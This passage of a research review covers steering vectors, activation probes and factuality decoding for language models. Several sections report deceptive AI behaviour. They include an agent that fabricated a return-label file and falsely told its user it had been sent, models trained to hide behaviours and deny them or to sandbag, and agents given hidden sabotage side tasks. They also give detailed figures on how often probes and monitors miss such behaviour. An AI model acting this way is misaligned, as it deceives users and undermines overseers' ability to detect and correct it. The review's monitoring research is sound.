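Steering can greatly change an agent's whole trajectory without producing the intended behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built steering vectors for five agent traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then converted the probe's weights into a direction in the model's residual stream.

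The test had 50 scenarios of up to five turns. The agent could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question, and its tools returned stored results instead of actually running. Each scenario was run under 36 settings, including one without steering, for a total of 1,800 runs.

Without steering, the agent mostly asked for help. Adding the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut its questions per scenario from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The table gives the best setting for each vector. The middle columns show the change from the unsteered agent in standard deviations. The unsteered figure for the last column is 38%.

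| Vector | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.87 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Tool use | −0.60 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | −0.58 | +0.80 | 46% |
| Persistence | −0.45 | +0.28 | 40% |
| Risk | −0.51 | 0.00 | 70% |

All five vectors made the agent ask fewer questions, and the three that worked best also made it act more. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly shift one general tendency, between acting independently and deferring to the user. Even the deference vector made the agent ask less when added, although Yap counts asking the user as the sign of deference.

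The choice of measures makes a single tendency easier to find. An agent scores as autonomous if it never asks the user and as deferential if it asks at least once, so these two scores are exact opposites. The remaining measures are the number of other tool calls, the number of turns, and the share of calls that run code or write files. An agent that asks less has more turns left for everything else. None of the measures records whether the agent finished the task, so we can't tell whether the extra activity was useful.

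The measures can't explain everything, though. The tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and autoencoder, and their probes predicted the two traits about equally well. But the vectors were almost at right angles, and one increased tool calls while the other only suppressed the agent's questions without replacing them with another action. Again, being able to read a trait from the activations gave little indication of whether steering along the same direction would produce it.

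The steering strength mattered just as much. With the tool-use vector at strength 2, the agent made no tool calls in 58% of scenarios, a higher share than without steering. At strength 3, it made 4.26 calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88% of the calls were web searches. A researcher who tested only strength 2 would have concluded that the vector suppresses tool use.

Steering autonomy only while the model generated tokens had no detectable effect. At a strength of 2, it raised other tool calls by 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 when Yap steered only prompt processing and 1.01 when Yap steered both. Yap attributes this to the model's design, which combines ordinary attention with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Herbster and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in an ordinary Llama model, so the design is probably not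 the whole explanation. The original form of CAA, which doesn't steer the prompt, might have no effect on an agent like this one.

Steering with a refusal vector can also make agents refuse harmless tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) steered three models that had become less safe after training for agent work. The researchers added the vector at each new token and reduced its strength by a constant factor as the reply went on, to avoid repetitive text. All three agents refused harmful tasks more often. The agents based on Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B also refused harmless tasks more often, and steering had relatively little effect on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers concluded that steering wasn't practical for this purpose.

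### Honesty in a deception game

The largest reported effect on a complete task comes from Among Us, a game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being found out. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or vote out both impostors. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) turned the game into a text version where agents move around a map, act in private and then argue about whom to eject. The agents get only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive.

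Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the impostors honest by steering Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features, but it didn't work. At small steering strengths the impostors played as before, and at larger strengths they began to hallucinate. The features had looked promising because the best one distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports the same result for the same model in another hidden-role game. Turning features with labels such as "tactical deception" all the way down or all the way up did not stop the model from lying about its faction.

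Herbster and colleagues then steered only the impostors in the same model with their own honesty direction. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the gentler mirror method. It also rose well above the unsteered rate on Qwen3.6 27B.

The most likely reason for the difference is how the directions were derived. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose their features by comparing answers to trivia questions under instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Herbster and colleagues derived their direction from the model admitting or concealing its own mistakes, which is much closer to an impostor's situation, and they also searched for the best layer and strength. A single autoencoder feature may capture only part of what the model uses to deceive, and *The Secret Agenda* suggests that some automatic labels are wrong.

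The two groups also measured different things. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe how the steered impostors behaved, whereas Herbster and colleagues counted wins. An impostor that hallucinates would probably lose, so the earlier steering might also have raised the crewmates' win rate, but merely by making impostors hallucinate.

The same doubt applies to the 95%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the wins to honesty, arguing that the target and mirror methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But honesty steering with the target method had lowered this same model's MMLU score by about 16 points, so the mirror method's 80% is more trustworthy. The rise on Qwen also supports the honesty explanation, because the target method did little damage to that model.

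It is also unclear how much lying helps an impostor. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that deception rarely improved win rates across 1,100 games. If that holds for these models, removing the lies alone shouldn't have made the impostors lose so many games. They may have confessed, stopped killing or played worse in general, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

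Steering the crewmates with the same vector would test whether it affects only honesty. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that crewmates almost never lie, so a vector that affects only honesty should leave their play unchanged. If the crewmates started losing, the vector would have to be damaging something else.

Even if honesty explains the whole effect, the success is unusual because the steered agents did their job worse. The best gains were between 1 and 10 percentage points in the coding tasks and tool-use conversations, where the agent also had to finish the work.

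### Steering during safety audits

An audit is another setting where the steered model doesn't have to finish a task. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, consists of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent tries to discover the behaviour with a set of tools, one of which lets it question the model while it is being steered. The investigator carries out a long agent task, but the steered model only has to reveal something about the behaviour in one of its answers.

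Herbster and colleagues supplied their honesty vector as that tool. With it, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 83% to 91% of the time across the two groups of models they tested. With the benchmark's original honesty vector it found the behaviour 35% to 39% of the time, slightly less often than the 42% to 44% without steering. The researchers credit both their selective methods and their new training examples, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. They took the vector from the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, before anyone had trained the hidden behaviours into it, so an auditor could prepare such a vector from a trusted version of a model.

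Herbster and colleagues report that researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 found that steering made dishonest models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning worked better. Steering reduced the rate of dishonest answers by 15% in the Anthropic work, compared with 60% for Herbster and colleagues on the MASK benchmark. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference to training examples and choice of layer. They may well be right, but a fair test would run both steering vectors on the same models and prompts.

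## Whether probes trained on short texts work on long contexts and agent records

Length affects probes differently from steering. A probe scores each token, but a monitor has to make one decision about a whole prompt, reply or agent run, so it must combine the scores. A rule for combining them that works for 50 tokens may fail for 500,000.

### Means, peaks and windows

Researchers call this step pooling. The simplest probe takes the mean of the scores, which dilutes a brief signal in a long text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes several alternatives. If sⱼ is the score of token j, two of them are

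maximum = the highest sⱼ

rolling mean = the highest average over any T tokens in a row

To see how they differ, suppose the probe flags a text when the combined score is above 0, ordinary tokens score −1, the tokens of a harmful request score +3, and T is 10.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, with a harmful request of 10 | +1.0 | +3 | +3.0 |
| 10,000 tokens, with the same request | −0.996 | +3 | +3.0 |
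| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +4 by accident | −0.9995 | +4 | −0.5 |

The mean detects the request only in the short text. The maximum detects it in both texts that contain it, but also flags the harmless text because of a single stray token. The rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly.

The maximum also produces more false alarms as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stray high score, a 1,000-token text triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token text almost always does. The rolling mean depends on the harmful tokens being close together. If the ten harmful tokens were spread evenly through the 10,000, no window would hold more than one, so the best window would average −0.6 and the probe would miss the request.

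### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems when they built Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on very long prompts. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted of an ordinary coding request surrounded by whole code repositories. In the harmful ones, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

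| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The linear probe and the 20-head maximum fail in the ways the example predicts. The attention probe's failure is more surprising, because it learns which tokens to weight more heavily. But its weights must sum to one. Suppose it gives an incriminating token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. Ten such tokens then get 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt and less than 0.2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

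Kramár and colleagues trained both the rolling attention probe and the AlphaEvolve design on short-context data only. The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Google's AlphaEvolve, an automated search that uses language models to write and improve programs, found the AlphaEvolve design. With a better pooling rule, this design reached a test error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long prompts. The attention probe cost 22 times as much to train because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The top designs trained on short texts did not differ significantly from one another, so there is little reason to prefer the AlphaEvolve design to rolling attention.

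The test error is a weighted mix of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, so a probe can have a low test error and still miss many attacks. The attention probe missed seven in eight long attacks but had a test error of 3.53%. The AlphaEvolve design had a test error of 2.53% but missed 32% of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% of these attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 13.5%.

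The long attacks suited the rolling designs because each contained a complete harmful request inside unrelated code, so the evidence stayed in one place however long the prompt was. These probes also read only what users sent, so the results don't show how well the same designs would find bad behaviour in a model's own writing or in an agent's record.

### When the evidence is spread out

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise high-stakes situations, such as a dam about to fail, from single user messages with a median length of 58 tokens. On real multi-turn conversations, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28. A probe that averaged over all tokens did best, at 0.774, and probes that read only the last token did worst, at about 0.69.

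For sycophancy the order was reversed, and last-token probes did better than averaging. They reached up to 0.879 on new maths questions. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in their last content word, such as the country where a city lies, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. No pooling rule is therefore best for everything. To choose one, a developer has to know where in the text the evidence will be, which is harder to say for an agent's record than for a templated reply.

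The drop on conversations probably isn't due to length alone, since the training messages were synthetic and the conversations were real. Bajwa and Poesio also point out that an earlier attention probe on a 70B model reached about 0.96 on the same conversations, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

Probes can fail just as badly when the texts stay short and only the kind of behaviour changes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested six kinds of probe in Mistral Small 3.1 24B on four sets of lies unlike the training examples. Each kind averaged an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half, so the activations contained usable information. When models denied knowing how to do something hazardous, a standard linear probe scored about 0.14, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more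 deceptive than the lies. If a probe trained on short lies fails on an agent's record, it may be because the agent lies about different things.

### Invented facts in long answers

Long answers mix true and invented details, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score each name, date and citation separately. They had models write detailed answers to factual prompts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each item and label its tokens. Their probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its own tokens, so pooling covers only a few tokens however long the answer is.

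On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trainable adapters to the model raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning, reached 0.71.

The researchers also tested directly whether short training texts are enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained some probes only on brief trivia answers and others only on long answers. On long answers, the short-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than the long-trained ones. Short answers cost much less to label, but training on more of them did not narrow this gap. On trivia answers, the long-trained probes scored less than 0.05 lower than the short-trained ones.

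The error rates are also much higher in long answers. The best probe for the 70B model found 95% of the invented items in trivia answers and 72% of those in long ones, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real items. If five of the 50 people, dates and sources in a report were invented, the probe would find three or four of them and wrongly flag four or five of the other 45, so on average more than half of its warnings would be false.

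Some of those apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The method is also less suited to errors in which every name is real but the claimed relationship between them is false.

### False alarms over an agent's run

A monitor can make an error at every turn of an agent's run. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for instance with a corrupted file or a notice from someone in authority. Runs averaged 16 turns. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label. An LLM judge compared what each agent reported with what had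 happened.

The researchers then replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. Each run's score was the highest probe score of any token the agent had written. On runs by Gemini models, 37 with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. Its results at fixed thresholds were weaker than that figure suggests. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume false alarms on different turns are independent.

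| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Innocent 16-turn runs flagged | Innocent 50-turn runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 15% | 39% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 28% | 64% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 56% | 92% |

The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. On these assumptions, a threshold that catches just over half of the deceptive runs would also flag nearly two-thirds of the long non-deceptive ones.

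The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for this probe, judging by its AUROC. AUROC is the average share of deceptive runs caught across all possible rates of flagging innocent runs. If r is the share of innocent runs flagged at the 2% threshold, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.432r, because the probe catches at most 56.8% of deceptive runs at that threshold and every stricter one. With an AUROC of 0.979, r is at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the same runs and scores, the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs. They report false alarms per turn, but someone reviewing flagged runs needs the rate per run.

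Even a 5% false positive rate can make most warnings wrong when deception is rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs are deceptive, the probe would catch about 11 of them and could wrongly flag up to 49 others, so as few as one in five warnings would be correct.

The training data included real agent runs as well as synthetic dialogues, so the experiment only partly tests whether a probe trained on short texts works on long ones. The probe also measures how GLM represents a finished transcript, not the state of the model that wrote it. With 37 deceptive runs, each one caught raises the detection rate by almost three percentage points.

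### Asking the agent after every step

The best results on agents come from a method that avoids most of the pooling. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) append a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer once as "Yes" and once as "No", run their probe on each version, and use the difference between the two scores as the score for that step. The probe reads only this short exchange, so the model's attention has to bring in whatever is relevant from the long record. Attention is much better suited to this than a fixed average.

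The probes' training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the assistant states something it has reason to believe is false. About 76% come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. Another 18% come from settings in which models wrote their own lies, such as deception games. The remaining 6% cover special cases, including very long contexts and assistants that misreport earlier tool calls. The training data therefore included some long and agentic examples, but most of it was simpler than the agent runs to which the probes were later applied.

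The tests used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. An LLM judge marked the step where the sabotage began, and the probe had to distinguish that step and the later ones in the run from all other steps.

| | SHADE-Arena (700 runs) | BashArena (3,140 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, AUROC | 0.987 | 0.980 |
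| Best text monitor, AUROC | 0.977 | 0.976 |

The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and they cost far more to run. The gap between probes and monitors is small in AUROC but much larger in the share of sabotage steps caught at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless steps. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps at that threshold than a monitor based on Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, results kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set, which suggests that earlier failures came partly from narrow training data.

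Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they tested it on, so the catch rates may be lower on new tasks. A 1% false positive rate per step adds up over a long run, as in AgentDecept. On BashArena, the long runs gave false positives unless the question was specific, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task". An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might not ask a question that specific.

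The agents also sabotaged their tasks because someone had told them to. The text monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt, while the agent's activations could reflect any instructions in it. This difference can't explain the whole result, because steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, and a probe that only recognised the instruction would have flagged those too. But a model's activations may differ when it sabotages a task without being told to.

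Evidence on lies that come from training is mixed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models at the UK AI Security Institute to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained lies, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50.

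Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They report AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a well-placed threshold. A simpler method did about as well as the probe. It asks the model whether it had been truthful and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

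### Detecting an error and correcting it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering along the direction that separates right from wrong trivia answers could correct the wrong ones. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and added the direction, at six strengths, just before each model began to answer. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

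As with tool calls, detection didn't guarantee control, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than its uniform result suggests. The probes were poor detectors, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models the model's own confidence was a better guide. The researchers steered at only one layer and one token. Strong steering might also be expected to correct a few wrong answers by chance, so correcting none may mean that the steering hardly changed the answers. As with steering against hallucination, a fixed direction also can't supply facts the model lacks.

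Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia, where the model should decline and doesn't need any missing fact to do so. From the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones. But when the researchers added the average difference between the two sets of activations, the model declined less often and made up more answers.

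Steering the model towards words that open a refusal worked better. The researchers took a detection direction built from the model's output vocabulary and rotated it 15 degrees towards such words. The model then declined 73% of the questions about invented things in one new set and 60% in another, and wrongly refused 1.8% of the questions about real things. For output format, the same direction worked for both detecting and removing unwanted formatting marks. One direction can therefore serve for both detection and control, but a developer has to test each use separately.

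Detection and steering can also work best at different layers. In the high-stakes experiments by Bajwa and Poesio, detection worked best at layer 20 of 32, while steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. The same experiments show how a short-answer test can overstate how well steering controls a model. Steering with the probes' directions changed how the model answered a yes/no question about whether a transcript was deceptive. But when the model wrote its own replies to unfamiliar prompts, their deception ratings barely changed, and strong steering made the text less coherent. The ratings came from one LLM judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human ratings. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which a model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement, but adding a vector could not target one without the other.

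A detector can still affect the outcome by triggering something other than steering, as when the refusal signal is used to decide when to intervene in tool calls. Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and replaced it with an admission of ignorance. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing invented answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

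False alarms do less harm when they only trigger a second check. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the prompts on which their probe was unsure, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

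## Decoding-time factuality methods on long answers

Stopping an answer when a probe detects an invented detail also discards correct material. Decoding-time methods try to prevent the error instead. Researchers tuned many of them on TruthfulQA, where an answer is a sentence or two long, whereas a report can contain a hundred claims. ITI is a steering method, but it has the same aim and was also tuned on TruthfulQA, so its effect on long answers is similarly uncertain.

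### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. Evaluators therefore have a language model split it into single claims, such as a date of birth or the director of a film, and check each one against Wikipedia or search results. Suppose an answer makes A claims and S of them hold up. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use these scores:

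precision = S / A

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of true claims expected of a good answer. Studies using LongFact, a set of prompts whose answers often exceed a thousand tokens, usually set K at 128, so any true claim counts, however trivial. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against facts taken from documents about the question, so padding doesn't raise the score. But most work has measured only precision, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). The paper adds that a flat list of claims can't show whether they are in a sensible order.

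Automated factuality scorers make mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with human judgments of 786 claims from biographies. FActScore, which checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, matched the human judgments 70% of the time. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, matched them 84% of the time but took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per answer. The paper's own scorer, which searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, matched them 89% of the time for about 7 cents.

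If answers are scored on precision alone, a model can raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims. Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 85 of them true. Its precision is 85%, its recall 66% and its F1 75%. If the model leaves out 40 doubtful claims, 12 false and 28 true, then 57 of the remaining 60 are true. Precision rises to 95% without any gain in the model's knowledge, but recall falls to 45% and F1 to 61% because the answer has lost 28 correct claims.

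*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that rewrites an answer from the parts that several sampled answers share. On GLM-4 9B, the method raised precision from 87.2% to 90.3%, but the average number of true claims fell from about 80 to 49 and F1 fell from 72.5% to 52.8%. These averages imply that it removed about 31 true claims along with six or seven false ones.

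Leaving out dubious claims can make answers much more factual. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 remove or tone down material from reasoning steps that scored poorly on a fact check, the answers' factuality score rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. But that fact check used a search engine, whereas a method that only adjusts the model's own token probabilities has no outside evidence about which claims are false.

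### From sentences to documents

Cheng and colleagues compared DoLa, which contrasts two layers, with ordinary greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They used three lengths of answer: sentences on TruthfulQA, lists of five achievements by a computer scientist, and LongFact documents. They also tested their own method, integrative decoding, which first samples up to 16 answers. It then makes one prompt from each, consisting of the question, the sampled answer and the question again, and picks each new token by a joint vote:

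next token = the one with the highest Σⱼ log p(token | prompt j, text so far)

A detail that appears in most of the samples gets support from most of the prompts. The table gives the changes from greedy decoding, in percentage points. The scores are the true-and-informative rate for sentences, the share of correct statements for biographies and F1 for documents.

| Model | DoLa: sentences | DoLa: biographies | DoLa: documents | Integrative: sentences | Integrative: biographies | Integrative: documents |
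|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +6.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +11.2 | +15.4 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +3.7 | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +4.7 | +6.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.1 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +9.2 | +15.2 | +8.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +7.3 | +7.5 | +3.4 |

DoLa made almost no difference at any length, so it had no short-answer gain that could shrink on longer answers. All six models were instruction-tuned, unlike the base LLaMA models on which DoLa first did well.

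Integrative decoding removed about 17% of greedy decoding's errors on sentences, 12% in biographies and 17% in documents. It raised precision on documents by only 1.5 points on average, but the greedy documents were already 87% to 96% accurate, which left little room for improvement. It also added about eight true claims per document, so it didn't gain precision by saying less. But even with only four samples, it took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

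The later study *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether DoLa's gains carry over to long answers, because in that study DoLa had large gains on short ones. It ran DoLa on TruthfulQA and on 120 LongFact prompts. These are the changes from greedy decoding, again in points.

| Model | TruthfulQA | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact F1 |
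|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.8 | +0.5 | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +13.9 | +0.4 | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +13.7 | −0.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +2.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | −7.6 | −0.7 | +2.6 | +0.7 |

DoLa raised three models' scores by 13 to 14 points on short answers, but raised their precision on documents by half a point at most. A large part of the short-answer gain may come from replacing empty replies, which wouldn't help with a document of a thousand tokens. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2's truthfulness rose by 7 points, while its informativeness rose by 16 from a low start of 52%. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, where 98.5% of the same model's greedy answers already counted as informative, DoLa gained 0.1 points.

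Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy, ActLCD, that decides at each token whether to contrast the layers. It gained an average of 12.3 points on TruthfulQA and 1.1 points of F1 on LongFact. That is better than DoLa, but most of the TruthfulQA gain still did not carry over to LongFact.

Even on short answers, DoLa can raise one score and lower another. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), it raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at picking the best TruthfulQA answer from 18% to 54%, but the share of probability the model gave to all the true answers together fell from 74% to 42%.

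### Moving ITI from TruthfulQA to LongFact

In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) learned ITI's settings on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to LongFact. They conclude that ITI transferred well to Qwen2 7B and poorly to Mistral 7B.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 87.54% | 55.42% | 69.02% |
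| | ITI | 88.01% | 56.73% | 68.50% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 88.18% | 59.23% | 72.15% |
| | ITI | 87.82% | 58.73% | 72.20% |

The figures don't support such a strong contrast. No score changed by more than 1.3 points, there were only 120 prompts, and in both models F1 moved in the opposite direction from precision and recall. ITI had also lowered Mistral's scores for written answers on TruthfulQA by 3 to 5 points. Mistral's poor result on long answers is weak evidence about transfer, because there was no short-answer gain to carry over. In Qwen2, ITI had raised one of the two TruthfulQA scores by almost 10 points, but very little of that gain appeared in the documents.

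### What remains on instruction-tuned models

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used FActScore to score biographies that three instruction-tuned models wrote with DoLa and three related methods. Only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and method beat greedy decoding, the best by 2.2 points. DoLa left Llama 3.1 8B's score almost unchanged and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 40.7% to 28.6%.

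Ryu and colleagues' own method, DESCAPE, estimates how much each candidate token depends on a block of layers that helps recall facts. It penalises unusually high values, which are more common for false tokens. It raised Llama's FActScore from 47.1% to 67.2%, but the gains on Mistral and Qwen were below one point. FActScore measures precision, and they don't report the number of claims alongside it, so the Llama answers may also have become less informative. In a pilot on 100 samples, switching on the penalty and a matching bonus added only 3.8 points, so other parts of the method may account for much of the gain.

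Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked how much these methods still add on short answers. The study, from June 2026 and since extended, covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three question sets, though not every combination. Its six controls are:

- training data that doesn't overlap with the test questions
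- several judges
- simple baselines, such as sampling at a low temperature
- separate analyses of refusals and answer length
- confidence intervals
- repeated runs

The table shows the change, relative to greedy decoding, in the share of Llama 3 8B Instruct's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. Greedy decoding scored 61.1% on the full set.

| Method | Questions | Change (points) |
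|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best of 4 strengths | 100 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| Best trained adapter | 817 | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | +3.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | 200 | +12.0 |

None of the methods that adjust tokens or activations beat a small change in temperature. The samples for DoLa and ITI are too small to rule out gains of a few points, and Sun had to reimplement both. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which one model assigns a higher probability than another does, is another case where caution made answers less informative. As its weight rose from 0.1 to 2.0, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend.

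All of this concerns short answers. If DoLa and ITI no longer help on short answers, length may not be the reason for poor results on long ones.

### The same answers under another judge

Self-critique prompts the model to review its answer and write a new one. Scores from the original judge, Llama 3.3 70B, showed a gain. Sun then had two other judges score the same stored answers. The last two columns show separate results for the 408 revisions longer than the first answer and the 382 shorter ones.

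| Judge | First answer | Revised | Change | Longer revisions | Shorter revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the judge, and almost all the disagreement comes from the longer revisions. Part of the problem was that the model had 128 tokens for its first answer but 256 for the revision. Of the 817 first answers, 595 stopped mid-sentence. One judge may reward a revision for being complete, while a stricter one finds more to object to in the longer text.

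Sun suggests that longer answers have more chances to fail when a single false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with six passes 74%. Both have an expected precision of 95% when scored claim by claim. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so it isn't known which judge was right. The trained adapter's result varied less across the judges, from −2.3 to +1.0 points, with no clear gain under any of them.

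### Errors that build up or facts that run out

Accuracy also falls with length without any intervention. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the first 100 words of the 500-word biographies were as accurate as the 100-word versions, and the number of claims grew in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the claims in the remaining 400 words were wrong, compared with 5.5% in the first 100.

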